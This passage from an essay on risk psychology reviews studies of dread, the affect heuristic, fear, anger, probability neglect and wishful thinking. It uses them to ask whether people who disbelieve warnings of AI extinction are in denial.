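The example also shows why it isn't enough to stop averaging. Each of the three people gives higher risk ratings to the hazards that he or she dreads more, but the denial claim is about differences between people judging the same hazard. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, point out that most researchers who stopped averaging had also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people, so nobody could tell which change had weakened the results. They separated the two changes using a survey in Santiago, Chile. The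 standard characteristics explained less when the researchers used individual ratings instead of averages, and the loss was similar when they compared people instead of hazards. Some of the unexplained variation that Sjöberg counts against the model may therefore come from using it to compare people, when it was built to compare hazards.

Langford, Marris and colleagues (1999), in *Simultaneous Analysis of Individual and Aggregate Responses in Psychometric Data*, recommend multilevel modelling, which estimates both patterns at once. For dread and risk, a simple version would be

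R(p, h) = a + B × D̄(h) + W × [D(p, h) − D̄(h)] + error.

Here R(p, h) is person p's risk rating of hazard h, D(p, h) is that person's dread of it, and D̄(h) is everyone's average dread of it. B describes how risk ratings differ between more and less dreaded hazards. W describes how they differ between people who dread the same hazard more or less than average. In the invented example, B is 15 and W is −10. The early studies estimated something like B, but we would need W to test whether people who are more frightened of a hazard also rate it as riskier.

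### What individual ratings look like

Marris and her colleagues interviewed 131 Norwich residents at home, for almost an hour on average. The residents rated 13 hazards on nine characteristics and answered five questions about the risk of each, including how much risk it carried and how many people it killed each year. As in the American studies, nuclear power came first for risk but only eighth for deaths.

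Across the 13 hazards, average dread and average risk correlated at 0.64. Marris and colleagues then calculated the correlation separately for each hazard, comparing the 131 people with one another. The table gives their results for seven hazards, and its first three columns of figures show correlations with the simple risk rating.

| Hazard | Dread and risk | Fatality of accidents and risk | Harm to future generations and risk | Dread and estimated deaths |
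|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Genetic engineering | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Ozone depletion | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Microwave ovens | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Car driving | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Terrorism | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| War | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

In Norwich, the link between dread and perceived risk was positive for all 13 hazards, though for war it was too small to distinguish from zero. People who dreaded nuclear power more than others did tended to call it riskier and to think it killed more people each year. The correlation between dread and perceived risk for nuclear power was a modest 0.42, which accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in how risky people said it was. Many people could therefore have been frightened of nuclear power while seeing little risk in it, or calm about it while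 seeing a lot.

These figures only partly support Sjöberg. Averaged over all 13 hazards, perceived risk has a correlation of 0.38 with dread and 0.31 with whether people would die when things went wrong, so dread did slightly better than this measure of severity. But harm to future generations, which is a belief about consequences rather than a feeling, also averages 0.38, so it predicted perceived risk about as well as dread did.

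Some people may choose high numbers whatever the question, but that probably isn't the main explanation in Norwich. It would produce a positive correlation between any two questions, and the residents' risk ratings had almost no relation to their ratings of how little the people exposed to each hazard knew about it, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.14.

That characteristic also provides a real example of the ecological fallacy. In the averages, the less people knew about a hazard they were exposed to, the fewer injuries residents thought it caused, with a correlation of −0.91. Within single hazards, this pattern almost vanished, with correlations from −0.19 to 0.10. In group discussions, residents gave the question at least three meanings, including the suspicion that powerful people were hiding the dangers from them.

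Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997) concluded in *Exploring the “Psychometric Paradigm”* that most of the links between risk characteristics and perceived risk still hold for individuals. That seems fair, though only 30 percent of the households they approached took part, and the sample leaned towards higher social classes.

People also differ in how they perceive hazards. Siegrist, Keller and Kiers (2005), in *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards*, analysed a Swiss postal survey of 26 hazards with a method that keeps people, hazards and characteristics separate instead of averaging across people. They found differences between individuals and related them to traits such as general trust. A later study of everyday consumer risks, *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception*, found that dread depended on the person as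 well as the type of product, and criticised earlier work for having "unfairly discounted" such differences. Nuclear power's position on a map of hazards is therefore an average over people who disagree a good deal.

### The Swiss study of 5G

The largest of these tests of individual differences concerns 5G, the generation of mobile phone networks that Switzerland was introducing in 2019. 5G resembles AI more than nuclear power does in that people disagree about whether it does any harm at all. For *Psychological Drivers of Individual Differences in Risk Perception* (2021), the psychologist Renato Frey surveyed 2,919 people chosen to match the Swiss population in age, sex and language region. He asked them how great the possible risks of 5G were and tested a range of possible explanations for their answers.

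*Schlussbericht*, Frey's (2021) final report for the Swiss environment office, reports that 65 percent of respondents rated the risk of 5G above the middle of a scale from 0 to 100, while some saw no risk at all. The three best predictors of a high rating were low trust in the authorities that regulate 5G, high dread, and a belief that one is unusually sensitive to electromagnetic fields. Men saw less risk, as did people who knew more about 5G. When Frey (2023) repeated the survey for *Veränderungen in der Risikowahrnehmung von «5G» im Zeitraum von 2019 bis 2022*, average perceived risk had fallen from 56 to 49, but the same three predictors were still the strongest, with dread now first.

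This is good evidence that dread is associated with perceived risk among people judging the same technology, even after allowing for trust, knowledge and other differences between them. It counts against Sjöberg's view that dread explains little of perceived risk and that trust in institutions matters only marginally. The Swiss results are consistent with his view that novelty is unimportant, because unknown risk was not among the factors that mattered for perceived risk.

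But Frey's "dread" has the same ambiguity as the older measures. He describes it as the perception of a threat, for instance from exposure that people can't control and didn't choose. Someone can resent a mast outside her window without being afraid of it. The risk question is ambiguous too, since "how great" could mean how bad the harm would be or how likely it is. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* describes some newer models that avoid these ambiguities by separately measuring fear or worry, the perceived likelihood of exposure, its expected consequences and their severity.

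Rating scales can also make concern look more common than it is. ESRI's *Public perceptions of electromagnetic fields and environmental health risks* reports a survey of 800 adults in Ireland. Only 2.7 percent mentioned electromagnetic fields when asked to name environmental hazards they knew of, but when respondents rated the fields on scales, their answers implied moderate concern. Some of the Swiss respondents who gave 5G a 60 may never have worried about it before they were asked.

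### Why a positive correlation doesn't rule out denial

Even if the Norwich and Swiss figures do measure fear and belief, they don't establish what causes the link between them. Fear may raise perceived risk, perceived risk may cause fear, or something else may cause both. For example, a man convinced that his phone gives him headaches has a reason both to dread 5G and to rate it as risky.

Denial can also produce a positive correlation between dread and perceived risk. Disbelief is supposed to bring relief, so people who have successfully denied a danger will say that it is unlikely and that it doesn't frighten them. On a questionnaire, they look the same as people who were never frightened. People who failed to deny the danger will report both fear and belief. If a survey includes both the successful deniers and those who failed, dread and perceived risk will rise together, even though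 fear made the deniers disbelieve.

The correlations do count against a less complete kind of denial, in which people reject the danger but stay afraid of it. If most frightened people were like that, the Norwich correlations would have been negative. A defender of the denial claim can still say that a minority remain afraid, or that denial usually gets rid of the fear. The second answer is awkward, because most people in denial would then not show the fear that was supposed to be evidence of it.

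Following the same people over time can help. For this purpose a researcher would measure fear and belief at one time and belief again later, then estimate

Belief₂ = a + b × Belief₁ + c × Fear₁ + error.

The coefficient c measures how later belief differed among people who began with the same belief but different amounts of fear. It should be negative if fear lowers belief and positive if fear raises it.

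Frey questioned 839 of his respondents again about two months later. People whose dread of 5G had risen also tended to see more risk than before, with a correlation of 0.19 between the two changes. Fixed differences between people, such as a lifelong tendency to worry, can't explain this correlation, because it is based on changes within each person. Changes in dread account for less than 4 percent of the variation in changes in perceived risk, though random error in both surveys probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is.

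However, it doesn't show whether dread or perceived risk changed first. Someone who put 5G out of his mind between the two surveys would report less dread and less risk in January than in November, which would add to the positive correlation. Even the equation above would fail to detect denial that took only a few minutes, because the denial would be over before the first questionnaire.

An experiment can detect even quick denial, because the researcher decides who gets the frightening version and records it. Someone who gets that version, pushes the thought away and reports no fear still counts as part of the frightening group. Suppose 200 people get the same evidence about a danger, half in a calm form and half in a frightening one, and then rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. The calm group averages 60. In the frightening group, 40 people deny the danger and report little fear and a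 belief of 20, while the other 60 stay afraid and report a belief of 70. Fear and belief are perfectly correlated within the frightening group, but its average belief is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 50, so the frightening version lowered belief by 10 points.

The Swiss project included an experiment, but it varied the information people received rather than their fear. Between the two surveys, Frey posted extracts from an expert report on mobile phones and radiation to three randomly chosen groups and sent nothing to a fourth. On average, the extracts changed neither dread nor perceived risk. The changes in dread that he observed therefore had causes that nobody controlled, so they can't show how dread affects belief.

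An average can also hide denial in an experiment. If only 20 of the 100 people in the frightening group had denied the danger, their average would have been 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 70 = 60, the same as in the calm group. The researcher would report that fright had no effect, although it had raised belief by 10 points in most people and lowered it by 40 in the rest. The spread of answers would still differ between the groups, so a test of the selective version of the denial claim has to compare the spread as well as the averages. Similarly, the Swiss average for perceived risk hardly changed between November and January, but many individuals' ratings rose or fell substantially.

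## Experiments on how feelings change judgements of risk

Psychologists have run many experiments in which they change how people feel and then ask them about risk. Much of this work tests the affect heuristic. According to this theory, people asked how risky pesticides are rely on a quick feeling that pesticides are good or bad, rather than on accident figures or toxicology. They use the same feeling to judge the benefits, so someone who dislikes pesticides will tend to call them both dangerous and useless, even though a dangerous chemical can be useful.

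### One feeling, two judgements

The theory grew out of a puzzle about how people judge risks and benefits. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that the riskier people thought an activity was, the less beneficial they thought it, and that this pattern was linked to whether they viewed the activity favourably overall. This is puzzling because people would probably ban a technology that was both very dangerous and useless, so among the technologies still in use, danger and benefit should if anything rise together.

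People might also rate beneficial things as less risky because they answer a different question from the one they were asked. Someone might say that vaccination is "not risky" when she means that it is worth the risk. The greater she thinks the benefits are, the lower she would then rate the risk, even if she had no feelings about vaccination.

Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested whether activities rated as riskier are also rated as less beneficial because the same people give both ratings. They had 575 young Swedish adults rate 64 activities. One group rated only risks, another only benefits, and a third rated both. Average risk and average benefit ratings correlated at −0.86 when different people gave them and at −0.85 when the same people did.

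Correlations like these depend heavily on which items are on the list. When Fox-Glassman and Weber had separate groups rate their 30 activities, risk and benefit were unrelated. The Swedish list included taking ecstasy, having an affair and vaccination, and someone who carefully weighed the evidence on each might also conclude that the riskier ones do less good. An experiment avoids this problem by keeping the list the same and changing how people judge the items.

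Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, report two such experiments. In the first, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items. Half had no time limit, while the others had 5.2 seconds per item, with an on-screen countdown. The time pressure was meant to limit analysis and make them rely more on feeling.

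For each item, the researchers correlated judgements of risk and benefit across the students to see whether those who saw more benefit also saw less risk. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under pressure and 0.07 without. For nuclear power, it was −0.30 under pressure and −0.07 without. With fewer than 30 students in each group, neither figure for nuclear power is clearly different from zero.

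The heuristic may matter less when people stop to think. The weak link among students with unlimited time is limited evidence for this, because they took only about 5.5 seconds per risk rating, compared with 4.4 seconds for the hurried group. Skagerlund and colleagues provide better evidence, having found that the inverse link was weaker in people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The test has three problems, each with a tempting but wrong answer that people have to notice and reject.

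In the second experiment, 219 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a paragraph about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. Some students read that nuclear power had a good safety record and that the Three Mile Island accident had harmed nobody's health. Their average risk rating for it fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph gave no information about benefits.

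The effect was less uniform than the averages suggest. Only half of the paragraphs changed the rating they were meant to change. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45 percent of the time, moved in the opposite direction 23 percent of the time, and otherwise did not change. Both ratings therefore changed as the theory predicts in about 23 percent of all cases (0.50 × 0.45).

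Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues publicly registered their plans and then repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022). The table shows the effect of each paragraph on the judgement it left out.

| What the paragraph claimed | Judgement it left out | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
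| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four results match the theory. In the fourth, reading that a technology had few benefits did not make people like it less or rate it as riskier, although the theory predicts both. The predicted effect was also missing for nuclear power and food preservatives in the original experiment. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may not be enough to change how people feel.

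Neither experiment measured how people felt about the technologies, so a feeling is only one possible link between the two ratings. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. They also cite a study that failed to find the inverse relationship, and another in which the number of deaths people could recall influenced their risk judgements more than their feelings did. Praise for a technology's usefulness does seem to make people think it less risky. It plausibly does so by making them like the technology, but these experiments don't establish that.

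### Fear raises estimates and anger lowers them

In the first major experiment on mood and risk, Johnson and Tversky (1983), in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, had people read a newspaper-style account of a tragic event and then estimate how often various causes of death occur. The sad story raised their estimates for many causes, and a happy story lowered them. These results are consistent with people judging risk only by whether they feel good or bad. If they did, fear and anger should both make the world seem more dangerous, because both are unpleasant.

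The sad story raised estimates for unrelated causes as much as for similar ones. If the story had worked by bringing examples to mind, one about a fatal fire should have raised estimates for fires more than for leukaemia. It didn't, which suggests that the mood itself changed people's estimates. This is one of the cleaner demonstrations that feeling can affect beliefs about how often bad things happen.

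Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, argued that unpleasant emotions should have different effects because each involves its own view of the situation. Frightened people feel uncertain and not in control, whereas angry people tend to feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it. In one experiment, they made people afraid or angry and asked them how likely they were to experience various good and bad events. Frightened people were pessimistic. Angry people were optimistic, and their estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of frightened people.

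The largest of these experiments, reported in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003), took place in the United States in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It used a nationally representative sample of 973 people aged 13 to 88. The researchers prompted some participants to dwell on what frightened them about the attacks and others to dwell on what angered them. Fear raised estimates of risk and plans for precautions, while anger lowered both. The same pattern held for the fear and anger that people already felt.

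This result counts against the general version of the denial claim. If people usually rejected frightening ideas, those who had just dwelt on their fear of terrorism should have thought further harm less likely. However, nobody in late 2001 could doubt that the hazard of terrorism existed, and the same is true of nuclear power. Lerner and colleagues also used news reports to evoke emotions, and a frightening report may contain bad news as well as cause fear.

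The average effect of fear is modest. *The Influence of Fear on Risk Taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 68 samples, with 9,544 people. Fear's average correlation with higher estimates of risk and more cautious choices was 0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The effect varied widely between studies, for reasons the researchers mostly couldn't identify. The average also combines experiments with studies that only measured how fearful people were, and estimates of risk with behaviour such as gambling, so it is a rough guide to how far fear changes belief. In some experiments, anxiety about an outcome has made people think it less likely.

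Jacob Coxon's resignation post gave readers something to fear and someone to be angry with. If the findings on anger and terrorism also apply to AI, readers who became angry should have judged the danger to be smaller than those who became frightened, even if the angry readers were more eager to see the laboratories punished. No experiment described here has tested this.

### When the size of a danger crowds out its probability

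Strong feeling can also make people care less about how probable something is, without changing how probable they think it is. This is called probability neglect. The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Students imagined an experiment that carried some chance of a brief, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid it. Other students did the same for a chance of losing $20. The table gives the median payments.

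| | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance rose from 1 to 99 percent, the amount people would pay to avoid losing money rose 18-fold, but the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half.

A standard formula makes it possible to say how unusual the shock prices are. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, and the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992 that a probability p has a weight in decisions of

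w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, people use probabilities as they stand. The closer γ gets to 0, the less the probability matters. The bracket has the same value for 1 percent as for 99 percent, so it cancels when one weight is divided by the other:

w(0.99) / w(0.01) = (0.99 / 0.01)^γ = 99^γ.

If the price people will pay is proportional to this weight, the money prices imply 99^γ = 18, so γ is about 0.63. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a similar value, 0.69, for losses of money. The shock prices imply 99^γ = 10/7, so γ is only about 0.08, which means the students almost ignored the probability.

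Later work has not consistently found such extreme neglect. In *A shocking experiment*, researchers had people choose between lotteries that could give them real shocks. They estimated the same weighting formula from these choices and got results similar to those for money. People may also have little idea what avoiding an imaginary shock is worth in dollars, so Rottenstreich and Hsee's students may have given vague prices for reasons other than fear.

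Another experiment, *Money does not stink*, did find that people paid less attention to probability when gambling with unpleasant smells than with money. The researchers first measured how much participants would pay to avoid a smell, then had them gamble either with the smell or with that amount of money. The result supports the idea that feelings make people neglect probability, although a bad smell probably causes disgust rather than fear.

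Rottenstreich and Hsee also reported that people preferred a dull prize to an exciting one when they were certain to get whichever they chose, but preferred the exciting one when the chance was small. According to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the large Many Labs 2 project failed to reproduce this in 2018 and found a very small effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08, less than a tenth of a standard deviation). That test concerned attractive prizes, so the finding on shocks could still be right, but the failed replication casts doubt on the broader theory.

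In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein draws on this kind of evidence to advise governments, arguing that when a risk sets off strong emotions, people pay remarkably little attention to how unlikely it is. His examples are the public reactions to abandoned waste dumps, the pesticide Alar and the anthrax letters of 2001. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), he says this neglect helps explain excessive reactions to unlikely catastrophes. Sunstein and Zeckhauser add in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010) that frightened people often exaggerate how much good precautions will do.

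The students who offered $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock knew the shock was unlikely, because the researchers had told them the probability. Probability neglect could therefore explain why somebody worries about extinction while thinking it unlikely, but not why somebody thinks it is likely. It could also help explain why people in the 1970s ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk while expecting it to kill very few people in an average year.

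If probability neglect applied to AI, people who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent would be almost as alarmed as those who put it at 50. But Wiggins observed that people take estimates of around 10 percent calmly. Either the thought of extinction by AI doesn't cause the strong emotion that Sunstein's argument requires, or people are avoiding that emotion.

### What the word "nuclear" adds

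It is hard to separate dread of a real technology from knowledge of its dangers. Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) tried to do this in *Limits to Deployment of Nuclear Power for Decarbonization*. They asked Americans to design a mix of electricity sources for 2050 that would cut carbon emissions. All participants received the same information about the risks of each source, but only some saw the sources' names. The researchers estimated that dread led people to choose about 40 percent less nuclear power than they would have otherwise.

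However, a name conveys information as well as feeling. Participants who saw the word "nuclear" could think of radioactive waste, weapons and Chernobyl, and some may have distrusted the risk figures for good reasons. The study measured what people chose, so it can't show whether they thought an accident was more likely.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI. They could describe, with and without the word "AI", a technology that its own developers can't reliably control and that has some chance of killing everyone, then ask people to estimate that chance. If the word lowered their estimates, something people associate with AI would be making them doubt the danger, but the researchers would still have to find out whether it was fear, fondness or a belief about how computers work.

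### Disbelief that comes from liking AI

The experiments on the affect heuristic suggest that disbelief in AI extinction could have a cause other than fear, since people who like AI should judge its risks to be low. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, reading one paragraph about a technology's benefits lowered people's ratings of its risks. Many people who hear about AI extinction have already read much more than that about AI's benefits, and many find it useful at work.

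On this view, people disbelieve the warning because it doesn't fit how they already feel about the technology. They don't have to feel or suppress any fear first. That would explain why someone can reject the idea immediately and cheerfully. To explain the same reaction as denial, one has to assume a fear that nobody can see.

If people doubt AI extinction because they like AI, they should play down all its risks, including dull ones such as billing errors and leaks of personal data. If they are protecting themselves from a frightening thought, their doubt should be strongest about extinction and weak or absent for the dull risks. The first explanation, unlike the second, also predicts that a run of bad experiences with AI products would make extinction seem more plausible, even if those experiences had no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone.

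Fondness for AI can't fully explain people's views on extinction, because the two often don't match. Bender and Ball both criticise the AI industry and reject the extinction scenario, while Clark, who helped found an AI company, thinks the danger is real. The experiments also measured general ratings of risk, which can be high because of unemployment or surveillance rather than extinction.

The people who like AI most may also know the most about it. Bengio might have said in a survey before 2023 that he liked AI and saw little risk in it. A researcher might then have wrongly concluded that he saw little risk because he liked it. Bengio says the reason was that AI systems performed poorly at the time.

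### The charge that fear inflates belief in AI extinction

Sceptics can use the evidence that fear raises estimates of risk to make their own debunking argument. They can argue that people who warn of AI extinction are afraid of it, and that fear makes people overestimate danger, so these people's estimates are too high and nobody else should defer to them.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a version of this charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He calls the reaction to AI a moral panic and says that the fear of being destroyed by our own creations is deeply rooted in our culture, through stories such as Prometheus and Frankenstein. He also argues that AI has no motives and so will not decide to kill anyone. Sunstein does not apply his theory to AI in his essays on probability neglect, but anyone who thinks AI extinction is improbable could cite them in support of the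 charge.

One reply to the charge that fear caused the belief is that the fear may have come later, as PauseAI's account of slow-building fear suggests. If so, it can't have caused the belief, though it could make people slower to give it up. The charge would be stronger if unusually anxious people were more likely to take up the subject, because their anxiety would have come before the belief.

Believers can also question whether the experiments apply to them. The people in Johnson and Tversky's study were clearly mistaken to raise their estimates for unrelated causes of death, because the sad story gave no information about those causes. But fear can also come from the evidence itself. A man who is frightened by finding a lump has good reason to raise his estimate of the chance that he has cancer, and his fear is no reason to ignore the lump. To debunk a belief in AI extinction, a critic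 has to show that the fear came from something other than the reasons for the belief, or that it strengthened the belief more than those reasons justified.

Calm or angry people don't necessarily estimate risk better than frightened people, even though fear raises estimates. Lerner and colleagues found that frightened Americans saw more risk of terrorism than angry Americans did, but that difference alone doesn't show which group was more accurate. If fear can push an estimate too high, anger or fondness can push one too low, so people who are angry at safety campaigners or who enjoy their work in AI have as much reason to check their estimates as people who are afraid.

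Even when fear has inflated an estimate, the size of the effect matters. Suppose a woman puts the chance of AI extinction at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and fear has doubled her odds. Without the fear, her odds would be 1 to 18, or about 5 percent, which most people would still find alarming. Her estimate would fall to 1 in 10,000 only if fear had multiplied her odds by about 1,100. An average correlation of 0.22 gives no reason to expect an effect that large, so a critic who wants to dismiss her estimate entirely still has to show what is wrong with her reasons.

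## Studies in which people disbelieve outcomes they fear

Slovic, whose questionnaires provided much of the evidence for the risk-research objection, also thought that fear could lead to denial. In *Perception of risk* (1987), he wrote that anxieties can "cause uncertainty to be denied". The same phrase appears in *Rating the Risks*, published eight years earlier, which traces these anxieties to "facing life as a gamble".

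Denying uncertainty is different from denying danger, though. Someone who can't bear to wonder whether a nearby reactor will fail can stop wondering by deciding that it won't, or by deciding that it will and moving away. The remark is also a one-line summary, not an experimental result. Showing that people deny dangers because they fear them requires evidence that dreading an outcome makes people think it less likely. The best such evidence comes from researchers who threatened volunteers with electric shocks and losses of money.

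### Seeing the safe pattern

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, report five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam each wore a device on one wrist that could give them a shock they had rated between 7 and 9 on a ten-point pain scale. A striped patch appeared on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. If the patch actually tilted in one particular direction, there was a one in three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds.

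The participants' answers had no effect on the shock, and accurate answers could earn them money. They therefore had no reason to say "left" when they thought the patch tilted right, except that believing it was safe would make the wait less unpleasant. The researchers kept switching which direction was dangerous, so a general habit of answering "left" couldn't distort the results. They measured wishful thinking as

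wishful thinking = accuracy for safe patterns − accuracy for dangerous patterns.

Someone who always reports the safe pattern scores 100 percentage points, someone who always reports the dangerous one scores −100, and an unbiased person scores about 0.

The other four experiments took place online and used money instead of shocks. In the third, participants judged which way eight patches mostly leaned. In the fourth, they judged whether there were more red or blue dots among 100.

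| Experiment | Participants | Unwelcome outcome | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One patch | 60 | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2. One patch | 221 | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3. Eight patches | 426 | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4. Dots | 407 | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5. One patch, losses | 300 | Losing £0.50 | about 14 |
| 5. One patch, gains | 300 | Missing a gain of £0.50 | about −5 |

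Across the first four experiments, people identified 78.1 percent of safe patterns correctly but only 69.8 percent of dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over guessing.

The effect was larger when the pattern was harder to make out. In the shock experiment, wishful thinking was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest. Wishful thinking was also greater in the other three experiments when the evidence was less clear.

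Anxiety might make people perform worse without making them hopeful. To check this, Engelmann and colleagues included rounds in the second and fourth experiments in which nobody could lose anything. Participants were less accurate in these rounds than on safe patterns but more accurate than on dangerous ones, so the threat had pushed answers towards safety rather than just adding mistakes. Some participants might also have thought that their answers controlled the losses, but the 81 percent who understood that their answers had no such effect showed 8.3 points of wishful thinking, about as much as the rest.

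Surprise probably doesn't explain the result either, because dangerous patterns were as common as safe ones. Participants had no more reason to doubt a left tilt when it was dangerous than when it was safe.

These experiments are good evidence that people can disbelieve something because they fear it, but the shift in belief was small. In the shock experiment, participants also reported how sure they were, and the payment scheme rewarded honest answers. On average, they put the chance that they had seen the dangerous pattern at 48.6 percent, when the true rate was 50 percent.

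### The price of a comforting belief

Economists explain such results by assuming that people choose comforting beliefs because these make waiting for a possible misfortune less unpleasant, even though they lead to worse decisions.

Suppose a woman's honest belief that she saw the dangerous pattern is p, and she can talk herself into a different belief, b. In the model that Engelmann and colleagues use, the belief that suits her best when the pattern is dangerous is

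b = p − A / (M + 2λ).

A is the anxiety she would feel if she were certain that the pattern was dangerous. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ (lambda) measures how hard it is for her to fool herself, which rises as the evidence gets clearer. To use invented numbers, if p is 0.7, A is 2, M is 8 and λ is 1, she lowers her belief by 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2, to 0.5. If the prize rises to 18, she lowers her belief by only 0.1.

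The model predicts more wishful thinking when the evidence is unclear or the outcome is worse, and less when accuracy is better rewarded. The prediction about unclear evidence held in all four experiments that tested it, but the prediction about worse outcomes did not hold. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but increased wishful thinking by only about 2.7 points, which could be chance.

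The third prediction held only under certain conditions. Raising the prize for accuracy, in one case 200-fold, did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments. Participants took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but they couldn't look again at a pattern that had already disappeared.

In the fourth experiment, the dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them. Among the 38 percent who sometimes counted, a bigger prize reduced wishful thinking. The 9 percent who always counted got 88 percent of their answers right and showed hardly any wishful thinking.

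Engelmann and colleagues therefore suggest a different model, in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by how clear the evidence is. Paying for accuracy helps only if it leads them to get better evidence. On this model, wishful thinking looks more like an automatic habit than a choice to give up money for comfort, although people still lose money by it. In the second experiment, when the prize was £8, accuracy was 60.3 percent for dangerous patterns and 71.2 percent when no loss was possible. The difference cost participants an expected £0.87 (0.109 × £8), or about ten minutes' pay on the website that recruited them.

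### Losses, gains and anxious people

The fifth experiment tested whether the prospect of losing money matters more than the prospect of winning it. One group started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever one of the two patterns appeared. The second group started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever the other pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8, but only the group facing losses showed wishful thinking. The second group was slightly pessimistic, perhaps because they were hedging, as the prize for correctly reporting the pattern that paid nothing would make up for the missed gain.

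The losses group also reported more anxiety, averaging 3.32 on a five-point scale against 2.88. This fits the idea that anxiety causes wishful thinking, but the groups differed by more in excitement than in anxiety. The experiment shows that losses matter but does not prove that anxiety is the reason.

Earlier laboratory studies may have had mixed results because they mostly offered gains. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2007 review by Krizan and Windschitl, who found that people tended to predict the outcomes they wanted but did not reliably give those outcomes higher probabilities. This is a reason for caution in applying the research to AI, since the dispute over extinction is about probability.

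People also differed in how much wishful thinking they showed. Most showed some, while others were consistently pessimistic. These differences were fairly stable: when the researchers split each person's trials in half, wishful thinking in the two halves correlated at about 0.5. These differences fit the selective version of the denial claim better than the general one.

More anxious people tended to show more wishful thinking, though the relationship was weak. If denial completely removed fear, the people who showed the most wishful thinking should have been the calmest. A survey might therefore detect at least some people who deny a danger and still fear it.

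People who play down a shock may not also play down a global danger. In an earlier draft under the same title, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022) found tentative signs that wishful thinkers were more likely to believe in an afterlife, but no link between wishful thinking and worry about climate change. If the same trait caused both kinds of denial, wishful thinkers should have worried less about the climate. The test is indirect, because people can worry a lot about something they consider unlikely.

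### Unwelcome news about health

Shocks and small losses are minor compared with illness and death. Psychologists have also studied how people respond to bad news about their health, but ordinary reasons for doubt are harder to rule out in these studies.

Jemmott, Ditto and Croyle (1986) tested students for a made-up enzyme deficiency and told some of them, chosen at random, that they had it. Those students rated the deficiency as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than students who were told they did not have it.

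A calm student might answer the same way, even though it looks like denial. Suppose one student in five has the deficiency and the test is right 80 percent of the time (an invented figure). Out of 100 students, 16 of the 20 who have it test positive, but so do 16 of the 80 who don't. A positive result is therefore right only half the time, while a negative result is right 94 percent of the time (64 out of 68). A student who feels well when he learns he has the deficiency also has some evidence that it can't be very serious.

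Ditto and Lopez (1992) studied how people check a medical test result. Students tested their saliva with a strip of paper. The researchers told some of them that a colour change meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had a deficiency. Decision Science News explains that the strip was plain paper that never changed colour. Students for whom no change was bad news waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them repeated the test.

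These students may have been stalling because they were afraid. But if they expected to be healthy, they also expected the strip to change, so it was sensible to wait. Another experiment in the same paper found a similar pattern where there was little to fear. Participants assessed another student by turning over cards with information about him. If they disliked him, they "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day".

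People can also be more critical of an argument because it conflicts with what they already believe, a tendency Edwards and Smith (1996) describe as widely accepted. Someone who thinks AI extinction is absurd will probably look harder for flaws in the case for it, whether or not the idea frightens her. To show that fear matters, a study has to separate what people want to be true from what they already expect.

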